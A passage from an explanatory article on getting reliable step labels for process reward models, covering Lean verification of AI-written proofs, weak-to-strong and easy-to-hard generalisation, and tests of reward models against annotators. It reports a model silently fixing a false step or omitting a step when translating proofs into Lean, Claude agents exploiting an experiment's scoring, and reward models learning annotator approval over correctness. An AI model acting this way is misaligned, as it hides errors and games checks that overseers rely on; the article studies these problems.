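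An author can also leave gaps. The keyword "sorry" makes Lean accept a claim without proof, and extra axioms can have the same effect, but both are easy to detect. uda-lab's *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, a project on an older result about fluid equations, reports that a single command lists only Lean's three standard axioms and no "sorry". The project page also warns that its theorems do not establish that the solutions are smooth or unique. No command can identify such limits, because a person has to compare what the theorems state with what readers might assume.

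### Whether the theorem is the intended one

Lean checks whatever theorem its user typed. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of a translator that should write "there are infinitely many odd numbers" but writes "prime" instead of "odd". The proof about primes compiles, and nothing in Lean reveals the switch.

Errors in definitions can be harder to spot. In another of their examples, a textbook defines $n$ as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution, then defines $r = 1/(n+1)$. Suppose the equation is $x_1 + x_2 = n$. It always has the solution $x_1 = n$ and $x_2 = 0$, so no such $n$ exists. But the Lean function for "smallest element" returns 0 for an empty set. The code therefore sets $r$ to 1 and proves statements about it, even though $r$ is undefined in the textbook.

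Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can decide, for every definition of this kind, whether the number exists. They conclude that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. The result applies to a translator that must correctly translate every possible text, and it is little evidence of how often translators fail on ordinary mathematics. A labelling programme can mark difficult cases "cannot judge", and a specialist can often settle a particular case, as the example shows.

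According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta claimed in spring 2026 to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. For one book, it reported formalising 56% of the target statements, but a member of the Lean community who went through them could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. The criticism comes from a forum discussion, so it does not establish a systematic error rate.

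On the Lean website's leaderboard for difficult formalisation problems, software verifies submitted solutions automatically, but new problems go through careful review before they enter the benchmark.

### From formal checks to step labels

The most reliable way to get step labels from a formal tool is to have the generator work in a formal language from the start. Kamoi and colleagues took this approach in FOVER, a method they published in 2025. They used the logic solver Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle to label the steps in models' answers to formal logic and theorem-proving tasks, then trained PRMs on those labels. No annotator has to understand the steps, so the human ceiling does not apply to the labels. But they cover only problems already stated formally.

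For reasoning written in ordinary language, a model has to translate each step first:

1. Write each step as a separate Lean claim, with "sorry" in place of its proof.
2. Let a proving program try to replace each "sorry" with a real proof, using the earlier claims.
3. If it succeeds, label the step valid.
4. If it proves that the claim is false, label the step invalid.
5. If it does neither, label the step "cannot judge".

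Labelling should stop at the first invalid step, as it did in PRM800K, because Lean can prove anything from a false premise. Suppose a solution includes the false identity x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)² for every x. Setting x = 0 gives 1 = −1. Any claim follows from this contradiction, so Lean could certify every later step, even if it is nonsense.

The proof may supply an argument that the generator never had, just as a helper's expansion of a step may, so a step can be "unjustified" even if its claim is proved.

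Translating a proof into Lean can also hide errors. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship public model, a written proof with the wrong factorisation above and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model corrected the factors, so the code compiled even though the written step was false. In a second test, they supplied a correct proof that rewrites a matrix in diagonal form, and the model returned a shorter proof without that step. Compiling such a translation gives no evidence about the omitted step.

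To see how these problems affect the labels, take an invented sample of 1,000 steps, 900 of them valid:

| Result of the formal check | Valid steps | Invalid steps |
|---|---|---|
| Proved, so labelled valid | 500 | 15 |
| Disproved, so labelled invalid | 0 | 40 |
| Neither | 400 | 45 |

The tools label 555 steps and get 540 right, an accuracy of 97%, but this figure overstates how useful the tools are. Of the 55 invalid steps that received a label, 15 passed because the translator repaired them, a false-accept rate of 27%. The 445 unlabeled steps are also likely to be the hardest, where human annotators most need help.

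Treating every unproved step as invalid would give 485 negative labels, of which only 85 would be right. The PRM would learn to reject steps that are hard for the proving program to prove. Supervision would then be limited by the software instead of by human annotators.

A programme can measure silent repairs by planting errors in written steps and counting how many of those steps are translated into Lean code that compiles. It should also have specialists compare a random sample of written steps with their formal versions. Bastounis and colleagues point out that translating the Lean code back into English does not remove the need for this comparison, because someone still has to confirm that the second translation is faithful and matches the original argument.

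### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced that it can. In about 88 hours, some 10,000 AI agents working in parallel had constructed a flow that starts at rest, is pushed by a smooth force, and reaches unlimited speed in finite time. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version of the proof.

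OpenAI released both the Lean code and a written paper, *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*. Scientific American reported that the Lean certificate "all but guarantees" the correctness of the proof. That is reasonable for the theorem, provided that the formal statement is right. But Bastounis and colleagues found that the guarantee does not extend to the paper, because in two places the Lean code proves something different from the written argument.

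The first is an estimate in Lemma 8.6. The lemma concerns an equation in which a source $F$ determines a solution $N^{-1}F$, and the estimate limits the size of the solution and its first $m$ derivatives. The paper needs $m+4$ derivatives of the source, while the Lean version needs $m+5$:

$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad\text{(paper)}$$

$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}} \qquad\text{(Lean)}$$

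The paper's estimate is stronger than the one proved in Lean, so Lean has not checked the step as written, though a specialist still could. The written proof breaks $F$ into waves of different frequencies. The $m+4$ derivatives of the source give $m+4$ powers of decay as the frequency rises. Taking $m$ derivatives of the solution uses $m$ of these powers, and solving the equation uses one more, which leaves three. In two dimensions, the sum over frequencies converges whenever more than two powers remain. The Lean proof arranges the calculation differently and has four powers left, but it needs an extra derivative.

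The second difference is larger. To show that two solutions with the same starting conditions are identical, the paper bounds a term involving pressure. The Lean code proves a different bound by a different method, and the two are hard to compare. The paper's method relies on a published theorem that the Lean argument doesn't use, so the Lean check would not have revealed an error in how the paper applied that theorem.

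Neither difference shows that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues make no claim either way. They also cannot say how common such differences are. They describe the manual comparison as very time-consuming and present only two cases from the Navier–Stokes proof in detail. GPT-6 Astra pointed out both within about three minutes, but the researchers had told it which lemma or bound they suspected, so this did not test whether it could find mismatches unaided.

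According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen, who led the study at Cambridge, thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean code makes the theorem more certain, but the written proof still needs its own review. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, complained that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

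For a labelling programme, a Lean proof of the final theorem is closer to outcome supervision than to process supervision, because it confirms only the written argument's conclusion. Marking every written step valid on that basis would repeat the mistake of trusting a solution's reasoning because its final answer is right.

### The 722 manuscripts

*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) reports that OpenAI published ten results in August, each with a formal proof. OpenAI's next large release, on 6 October, was formally checked less thoroughly. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times) reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems.

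OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. Infobae reported that, according to the repository, about 42% of the main results had been formalised. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in Information Age (2026) that OpenAI claimed to have formalised 300 main results, which is also about 42% if each manuscript has one main result.

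The coverage of formal verification may vary between fields. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts related to number theory, his specialty, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). One mathematician's selection is too small to establish a pattern, but a programme that relied on formal labels should report coverage by subject and difficulty.

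The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but the true error rate could be far higher because that figure includes only problems found so far.

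Reports differ on who found the sign error, which was discovered only after publication. The answer matters for judging OpenAI's own checks. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which lists Retraction Watch and *Nature* among its sources, says that, according to OpenAI, an internal audit found the error. Mint, citing Retraction Watch, also reports that OpenAI identified it. But Infobae, citing Scientific American, reports that experts detected it. Both could be true if the experts were working with OpenAI, but none of these accounts names them.

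Lean easily catches mistakes like a sign error, as long as the translator copies them faithfully into the formal proof. A person with modest expertise and enough time can find them too. The withdrawals are therefore better evidence of hurried review than of a human ceiling. All three should count as one mistake because the error spread through dependent work.

Experts' opinions of the release varied widely. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried most about the proofs without Lean verification. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the day of publication the start of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

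Others could hardly read the AI-written proofs. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of them as AI junk and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Lee described a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

These complaints are easy to mistake for evidence of the human ceiling. Lee's colleague knew the problem well, so his difficulty may have been with the writing rather than the mathematics. More expertise would not necessarily help him, but a clear rewrite might. A programme can test this by having someone rewrite a sample of unreadable steps without changing the argument, then asking the same annotators to label both versions. If they label the rewritten steps more accurately, the writing was the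 problem. If they understand every sentence and still cannot tell whether the step follows, the reasoning is too hard for them.

Lee also asked one of OpenAI's own public models, GPT-5.6 Sol, about the release. The response described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". This is weak evidence of an error, since a model judge can reject correct but surprising work.

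None of these reviews measured the accuracy of step labels. Mathematicians chose which papers to read and judged them as publications, without marking individual steps against a known standard. The release shows that specialists can struggle with AI-written proofs for several reasons at once, but it cannot show how often contractors would mislabel steps in training data or what a reward model would learn from their mistakes.

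### The Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI announced its next major result only after a Lean version was ready. Yang–Mills theory underlies physicists' account of three of the four fundamental forces, and another Millennium Prize Problem requires a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and has a mass gap, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced that it had proved the existence of the theory. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a post on a critical blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, quotes the company's timetable, in which the model finished its written proof on 9 September and the Lean version was ready on 16 October.

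OpenAI gave the 1,147-page written proof to a committee of five physicists, who kept it private until they could be convinced it was correct. The mathematicians who advise OpenAI on such releases called for immediate publication.

On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied. Its members had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They published the code but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. Their approach avoids much of the human ceiling, because experts can judge a theorem's statement and definitions without following its proof. But it produces one verdict on the theorem and doesn't label the steps in the 1,147-page proof.

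*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, on the same blog, disputes even that verdict, arguing that OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence. It quotes the official problem statement, which excludes such a result unless the author also proves further properties, such as the mass gap. The committee's approval carries some weight because one of its members, Arthur Jaffe, wrote that statement with Edward Witten. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone". Lean cannot settle the dispute, because both sides can accept every line of the code and still disagree about whether it solves the official problem.

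The committee has since released the written proof and further assessments, according to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a later post on the blog. Most of the assessment of the Yang–Mills material checks whether the Lean theorems match the claims in the text. This is useful, but it doesn't establish whether the formal and written proofs match step by step. Bastounis and colleagues found the differences in the Navier–Stokes proof by comparing those steps.

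The released documents also cover theories closer to real particles, including one that OpenAI presented as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics. The blog objects that the construction lacks a Higgs field, an essential part of that model. Right or wrong, this objection is about physics. A formal proof can show that a conclusion follows from a set of equations, but finding out whether those equations describe the world requires observation.

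### Fields with no formal language to fall back on

Formal labels are available where people can write down both the rules and the claim exactly. This includes much of mathematics and logic, and the parts of computing where an engineer can specify what a program must do. Even then, the specification may not capture what the software's users need.

Medicine, law, history and public policy have no formal proof language for most of their reasoning. A model recommending a drug might diagnose an infection from the symptoms, choose an antibiotic and calculate the dose from the patient's weight. Software can check the calculation, but whether the symptoms support the diagnosis depends on clinical evidence that no set of axioms contains, and two good doctors may disagree about the antibiotic. In law, a program can confirm that an argument applies a filing deadline correctly, but a court has to decide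 whether a delay was reasonable.

A programme in these fields can still use software to check calculations, dates and simple logical inferences, which leaves annotators more time for the other steps. The software's labels will mostly cover the steps that are easiest to state precisely. If the programme reports the accuracy of these labels as the accuracy of the whole dataset, the steps that depend on professional judgment will look far better supported than they are.

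## Training on steps people can judge and relying on generalisation

Where no software can check the reasoning, a programme can collect labels only on steps that annotators judge reliably, train a PRM on those labels, and use it to score harder reasoning. If the PRM remains accurate on the harder steps, it shows easy-to-hard generalisation. A programme that gives "cannot judge" steps zero weight in training already relies on such generalisation to some extent, because the PRM will have to score similar steps later.

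In weak-to-strong generalisation, annotators label the hard cases too and get many of them wrong, and the developer hopes that a strong model trained on those labels will become more accurate than the labels themselves. A PRM trained this way may learn the annotators' mistakes. Easy-to-hard training avoids that problem because its labels are correct, but hard steps may be too unlike the training data for the PRM to judge them well.

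### Reward models trained on easier mathematics

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested the easy-to-hard strategy on MATH, whose problems range from level 1 to level 5. They treated levels 1–3 as easy and levels 4–5 as hard. They trained PRMs only on step labels for easy problems, then used them to score solutions at every level.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter generator to imitate solutions to easy problems, then continued its training with reinforcement learning, using different rewards. The table gives the percentage of test problems it solved. The first two columns of results use human step labels from PRM800K. The last column repeats the experiment with different training solutions and step labels from rollouts.

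| Training after imitation | Easy problems, human labels | Hard problems, human labels | Hard problems, rollout labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 12.2 | 14.9 |
| Final answers, easy problems only | 42.0 | 14.1 | 15.3 |
| Easy-trained PRM on all problems, plus easy final answers | 45.4 | 14.9 | 16.0 |
| Final answers, all problems | 42.0 | 10.7 | 13.4 |

The generator trained with the PRM did better on hard problems than the one trained on all final answers, which included the answers to hard problems. But the percentages imply that the test had about 262 hard problems, so the differences are small. With human labels, the PRM-trained generator solved 39, compared with 28 for the generator trained on all final answers. A generator trained only on easy final answers solved 37, so adding the PRM gained only two. Adding the PRM also gained two when rollout labels were used.

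Sun and colleagues also decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on 500 separate problems from all five levels. Some answers to hard problems therefore influenced the result, even though the PRM never trained on them.

The PRMs were more clearly useful for choosing among sampled solutions. In weighted voting, each solution votes for its final answer, and solutions with higher reward scores count for more. Weighted voting beat a simple majority vote, by a wider margin on hard problems than on easy ones. Picking the highest-scoring solution worked less well, perhaps because it gives more influence to the reward model's rare large mistakes. The gains were largest in algebra and precalculus, and smallest in counting and probability.

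A similar test on programming problems used a reward model trained on whole solutions to introductory problems. Using it to choose the best of 16 programs from a 34-billion-parameter generator raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 6.0% to 10.7%. On 100 competition-level problems, the number solved rose from one to three with the same generator and from none to three with a smaller one. These counts are too small to show whether the reward model helped on the hardest problems.

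Known answers and software tests provided an independent check on these results, but only on final answers and finished programs. The accuracy of individual step scores was not Sun and colleagues' main measure. Zhang and colleagues' ProcessBench results for their PRM trained on PRM800K come closer to testing step labels, because experts had marked the errors in the solutions. That PRM was trained only on MATH problems, and its F1 score fell on the harder sets. On OlympiadBench it still accepted most of the correct solutions, but its scores imply that it found the first error in only about 36% of the flawed ones.

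Difficulty may not explain the whole decline. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that a PRM can struggle because the questions are harder than those it was trained on or because a different generator writes its steps differently. Zhang and colleagues' test used solutions from different generators than the one behind PRM800K. Anyone who applies a PRM trained on easy questions to a new, stronger generator will also face both changes at once.

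### How far easy training carries

More recent studies suggest that training on easy problems helps most on slightly harder ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the results of thousands of language models to rank the questions in six benchmarks by difficulty. They divided each benchmark into ten levels, trained models on one level at a time, and scored their answers on the other levels against the known answers. The gains were largest on neighbouring levels and shrank as the gap in difficulty widened. When the gap was wide, training sometimes made a model worse.

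These models learned to answer questions rather than judge solutions, and Sun and colleagues had found that judging generalises better. The study is therefore a reason for caution about PRMs, but it doesn't test them directly.

Kordi and colleagues also found that the questions people consider hard are often not the ones that are hard for models. The number of reasoning steps in a solution had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on GSM8K, but −0.08 on MATH. A labelling programme has to select steps its annotators find easy, but for the model those steps may be either similar to the hard ones or very different from them. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) notes that difficulty has no generally accepted definition. A programme should record how often annotators judge each kind of step correctly and how often models do.

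Generalisation also depends on the training method. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on tasks that can be drawn as small graphs and tested them on larger ones. Every method except plain imitation of solutions improved results on the larger graphs, and reinforcement learning helped most, but accuracy still fell as the graphs grew.

Hard reasoning may also contain kinds of error that never appear in easy solutions. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trained a generator to make errors that fool a PRM while the PRM learned to detect them. Models using this PRM were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average than with the strongest existing PRM tested, and 5.3 points more accurate on tasks unlike the training data. The method needs no human step labels, but these figures measure how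 well the models solved problems, not how accurately the PRM judged each step.

### Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

Researchers usually study weak-to-strong generalisation by replacing the human annotator with a small model, so they can compare its labels with the truth. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues developed this approach at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do, and called that copy's accuracy the strong ceiling.

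The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far the student gets from the supervisor's accuracy towards the ceiling:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is

$$\frac{72 - 60}{80 - 60} = 0.6$$

A PGR of 0 means the student is only as accurate as its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. The measure is unstable when the ceiling is close to the supervisor's accuracy. If the supervisor is at 60% and the ceiling is at 62%, a one-point change in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.5. PGR also doesn't show which mistakes the student avoided. A student could reach 0.6 by avoiding only the supervisor's careless mistakes and still share all of its blind spots.

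Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. On 22 language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size.

Results were weakest for reward modelling, the task most like training a PRM. Students learned to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred, and usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Further training on the text of the responses, without the preference labels, raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Combining this with stopping the training at the best moment brought the PGR to 30–40%, but the researchers needed the correct labels to identify that moment.

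Adding a confidence loss to training improved results on the language benchmarks, though not on every dataset. This loss rewards the student's confident predictions even when they contradict the supervisor's labels, so it could also reinforce confident mistakes. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Burns and colleagues could check the language and chess results against benchmark labels and known best moves. For reward modelling, they treated human preferences as the truth, so that experiment cannot show whether a model can judge better than people. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) raises the further concern that weak-to-strong reward models' improvements on familiar preference data may not carry over to other kinds.

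The researchers also warn that their experiments may be too optimistic about human labels. A model trained on human writing is likely to be good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes, but it has had far less training in predicting the mistakes of a small language model. In their experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, but a strong model may copy human errors much more easily.

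Two further experiments in the paper are relevant to the easy-to-hard strategy. Models trained on chess puzzles that people find easy improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than models with no puzzle training. The researchers also tried keeping only the labels their weak supervisor was most confident about, between 5% and 20% of each class. This helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but not when they were 70–80% accurate. Labels from a well-run programme are usually more accurate than that, so discarding all but the most confident ones may not improve the PRM.

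In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported much higher recovery on a small-scale version of the problem. Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A group of Claude agents then reached 0.97 after 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000. The student had 4 billion parameters, the supervisor had half a billion, and the task used a chat dataset.

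Anthropic also found that the agents exploited the scoring in ways the researchers had not expected. The headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the results later "vanished in production". The experiment shows that a method can recover almost the whole gap on one dataset, but it is weak evidence that the same method would work for step labels on hard reasoning.

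### Choosing among weak labels in biology

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) applies weak-to-strong training to PRMs in biology, where expert step labels are scarce. It uses questions about what happens in a cell when researchers suppress a gene, such as whether suppressing ABCF1 in a certain line of liver cells changes the activity of another gene, ARCN1. A small model wrote 351,000 chains of reasoning in answer to such questions.

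No human labelled the steps. A larger model judged each one under three different prompts, with the correct final answer in view, and three smaller models produced rollouts from it. The majority verdict became the step's label. The researchers then measured two kinds of agreement:

1. **Agreement on the step.** They subtracted the variance of the individual labels from 1. If all six labels match, the score is 1. If five say "correct" and one says "incorrect", the variance is 5/6 × 1/6, or about 0.14, and the score is 0.86.
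2. **Agreement on similar steps.** They found the 20 steps closest in meaning and averaged their agreement scores. One version considered only steps about biologically similar genes.

Each step falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it scores high or low on each measure. The researchers selected chains of reasoning to represent the four groups more evenly, and in separate tests they trained only on the labels from certain groups.

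In the test, each PRM chose the best of eight answers about a type of cell left out of its training. The PRM trained on 100,000 selected chains had an F1 score of about 64.5, and the one trained on all 351,000 had about 64.0. PRMs trained on PRM800K's mathematics labels scored about 57.5. Selecting chains therefore cut the training data by about 70% without lowering the F1 score, though the half-point gain is too small to show that selection improved the PRM.

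Other results were mixed. On a different biological task, selected data gave F1 scores of about 89, compared with 87.4 for the full set. But when another model wrote the answers about the left-out cells, the full set did better, scoring 70.6, compared with 68.4 and 69.7 for two selected sets.

Training only on steps with high agreement on both measures used about 62% of the labels and worked almost as well as training on all of them. Results on the left-out cells improved when the researchers added steps that had conflicting labels but were similar to steps with high agreement. Some of these added steps were probably hard rather than mislabelled, so a programme that drops every disputed step may lose useful examples.

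Chan and colleagues checked the chosen answers against known results, but no expert checked the steps. The experiment therefore shows that the PRMs helped select correct answers, but not whether they judged the biology in each step correctly. Like other filters based on agreement, the method would miss a mistake that all the models share. The paper's theoretical guarantee assumes that a label's estimated reliability equals its true chance of being correct, and a shared mistake would also break that assumption.

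### Does the reward model learn truth or approval?

Both strategies depend on what the PRM learns from its labels. One side of the dispute holds that a strong model already represents whether a step is correct, and that training only has to draw this out. For example, Burns and colleagues suggest that a model that can write complicated code should also be able to tell whether the code does what the user asked.

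Their best evidence comes from training a linear classifier to read the right answer from the student's internal activity. Trained on correct labels, the classifier was 72% accurate on average. Its accuracy rose to 78% when they trained the student on the supervisor's flawed labels before training the classifier on correct ones. Training the whole student model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the right answer easier to read from the student's activity, but the researchers still needed correct labels to train the classifier.

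The opposing view is that a PRM can just as well learn "what an annotator would accept". Burns and colleagues note that earlier theoretical work calls such a model a "human simulator". In their experiments, the student often agreed with its supervisor more frequently than the supervisor was right, so it must have copied some mistakes. In reward modelling with a large gap between the two models, the student's accuracy rose and then fell within one pass through the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes, from a theoretical analysis, that developers should avoid training too long on weak labels.

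Burns and colleagues then made copying as easy as possible by writing the supervisor's verdict into each question. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and even with the confidence loss it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046. A model that can predict its annotators' verdicts may behave in a similar way, although no labelling programme would show a PRM those verdicts.

Labels on easy steps do not determine whether a PRM learns to accept valid steps or to accept what annotators would accept. If annotators judge 10,000 easy steps perfectly, both rules fit every label. If the same annotators are right on only 65% of hard steps, the two rules disagree on the other 35%. Adding 1,000 hard steps labelled by these annotators would make matters worse, because about 350 of the labels would be wrong and only the second rule would fit them. Leaving out the hard labels removes this pressure towards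 the second rule but does not favour the first. Adding a few hard steps labelled by a specialist or checked by software would favour the first rule.

The two sides predict different results in the following cases:

| Observation | If the PRM learned correctness | If the PRM learned approval |
|---|---|---|
| Valid steps that annotators usually reject | High scores | Low scores |
| Invalid steps that annotators usually accept | Low scores | High scores |
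| Two PRMs trained by groups with different blind spots | Similar scores on steps the groups dispute | Each PRM sides with its own group |
| Longer training on flawed labels | Accuracy holds steady or rises | Agreement with annotators rises while accuracy falls |

A PRM may give a valid step a low score because it has learned to predict annotators' approval, or because the step is too hard for it. Comparing its accuracy on steps that annotators misjudge with its accuracy on equally difficult steps that they judge correctly helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose the PRM is right on 60% of the steps that annotators get wrong. If it is also right on about 60% of the comparison steps, it probably lacks ability. If it is right on 95% of them, it has probably learned the annotators' mistakes.

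*Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback-truth gap* (2026) measures something similar by subtracting a learner's agreement with the truth from its agreement with the feedback it received. Across 90 combinations of dataset, model design and noise level, the gap grew as the feedback became noisier, but it almost disappeared in 15 of them. How closely learners follow wrong feedback varies, so a programme has to measure the gap for its own PRM.

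A PRM's confidence may give some warning of errors. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) describes strong models that become confidently wrong where the weak supervisor has blind spots, and finds that variance in the strong model's outputs could be an early warning sign. Testing the model on the supervisor's known blind spots can then help show whether it inherited a mistake or failed where the supervisor was only uncertain. These experiments used preferences about safe and helpful responses, so the warning sign still needs testing on reasoning steps.

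Whether a model generalises from steps people can judge probably also depends on its earlier training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained generators with little data, noisy rewards or rewards that did not use correct answers. The models that generalised improved gradually, with their rewards and test results rising together, while those that reached high rewards quickly tended to memorise. Llama-3.2-3B at first failed under all three conditions, but succeeded after further training on mathematical text and worked examples of reasoning. A programme that changes the base model for its PRM should therefore repeat its tests, even if the labels and annotators stay the same.

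## Testing whether a reward model is better than its annotators

Developers usually test a PRM on labels they held back from training. If the same annotators wrote those labels, the test cannot show whether the PRM has become more accurate than they are. Suppose the annotators mislabel 80 of 1,000 test steps. A PRM that judged every step correctly would score 92%, while one that copied all their mistakes would score 100%.

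To find out which PRM it has, a programme needs verdicts that do not come from its own annotators.

### Tasks with a hidden answer

The easiest test to run uses gold questions whose answers the annotators cannot look up. The annotators label the reasoning steps as usual, the PRM scores the same steps, and the programme compares both with the truth.

The base model must not have seen the material either, or the PRM may succeed from memory. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* addressed this by changing numbers, renaming points and adding irrelevant details in 400 olympiad problems. Five models scored 1.8 to 3.5 points lower on the altered versions, though some of the changes may also have made the problems harder.

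Testing a PRM requires knowing which steps fail, as well as the final answer, because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. One problem in the same paper asks for all strictly increasing functions g, taking every real value, that satisfy g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. A model assumed that g was a straight line, found g(x) = 5x, and declared it the only solution. The answer is right, but the model never ruled out functions that are not straight lines.

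Formal proofs can supply that knowledge if someone has stated the claims correctly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI benchmarks, uses Lean to check solutions to 68 problems. Google's collection of formal conjectures already contained 50 of the statements, and Epoch AI had an AI system write the other 18. Those 18 have passed an initial review, but Epoch AI warns that its staff are not Lean experts and that there may be errors.

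In other fields, the correct answer often becomes known later. For example, a biopsy can show whether a tumour was malignant, but it tests only the conclusion, as a final answer does in mathematics.

### Sandwiching

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed testing supervision on tasks where a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group supervises the model without help from the more capable group, which then checks the result. Researchers call this sandwiching. It works in any field that has both novices and experts. For example, people without medical training could supervise a model's health advice, and doctors could judge the outcome.

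Bowman and colleagues ran an early trial in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered multiple-choice questions, some on specialist subjects and some about long passages they had too little time to read properly. They could discuss each question with an unreliable AI assistant, and they did substantially better than the assistant alone or people working without it. The researchers used the questions' known answers in place of the expert group.

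In the newer trials by Jain and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, people also judged a model's work, and researchers compared their verdicts with known answers. All three trials measured the verdicts people reached with help, but the researchers did not train a PRM on those verdicts, so the trials don't show whether a PRM would improve on them.

A labelling programme can add that stage. It could have mathematicians from other fields label steps in algebraic number theory, train a PRM on their labels, and have number theorists check 1,000 new steps. Suppose the labellers are right on 78% of these and the PRM on 84%. The PRM is more accurate than its annotators, but their labels may not be the reason. If the base model was already right on 83% when prompted to judge the steps, training on the labels added only one point.

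Sandwiching needs experts who can check the result. If a project's annotators are already the best available specialists, nobody more expert can do this. The project can instead repeat the experiment with undergraduates, doctoral students and professors each labelling the same research-level steps. If the PRM's accuracy drops sharply whenever the labellers know less, there is little reason to expect it to stay accurate once the generator's reasoning surpasses the professors'.

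### Planted errors and unusual valid steps

A PRM can also pass a test for the wrong reason, for instance by rejecting every step that looks unfamiliar. This is harder when the test uses pairs of similar steps, in which one step applies an advanced technique correctly and the other violates a condition the technique requires.

The Gelfond–Schneider theorem provides a good pair. It applies when the exponent is irrational and algebraic (a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients).

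- Valid: "By the Gelfond–Schneider theorem, √2 to the power √2 is irrational."
- Invalid: "By the Gelfond–Schneider theorem, √2 to the power log₂ 9 is irrational."

The theorem does not apply because log₂ 9 is not algebraic, and the power equals 3, as in the earlier example. A PRM biased against the theorem will reject both steps, and one biased towards steps that name it will accept both. If the programme gives credit only when the PRM classifies both steps correctly, random guessing earns credit on a quarter of the pairs.

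The programme has to choose these steps before its annotators label them. If it instead collected 100 steps that most annotators had got wrong, their majority verdict would score zero by construction, and a PRM that guessed at random would appear to beat it by 50 points. If the programme does want to use such steps, new annotators should label them, because some of the original mistakes were probably slips that other people will not repeat.

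### Reviewing disagreements

The tests so far use steps that someone selected or constructed. To compare a PRM with its annotators on ordinary steps, researchers can have both judge the same steps and send only the disagreements to experts.

Suppose they judge 5,000 steps and disagree on 200. Experts side with the PRM on 130 of these and with the annotators on 70. Let $k$ be the number of the other 4,800 steps on which both are right. The two accuracies are

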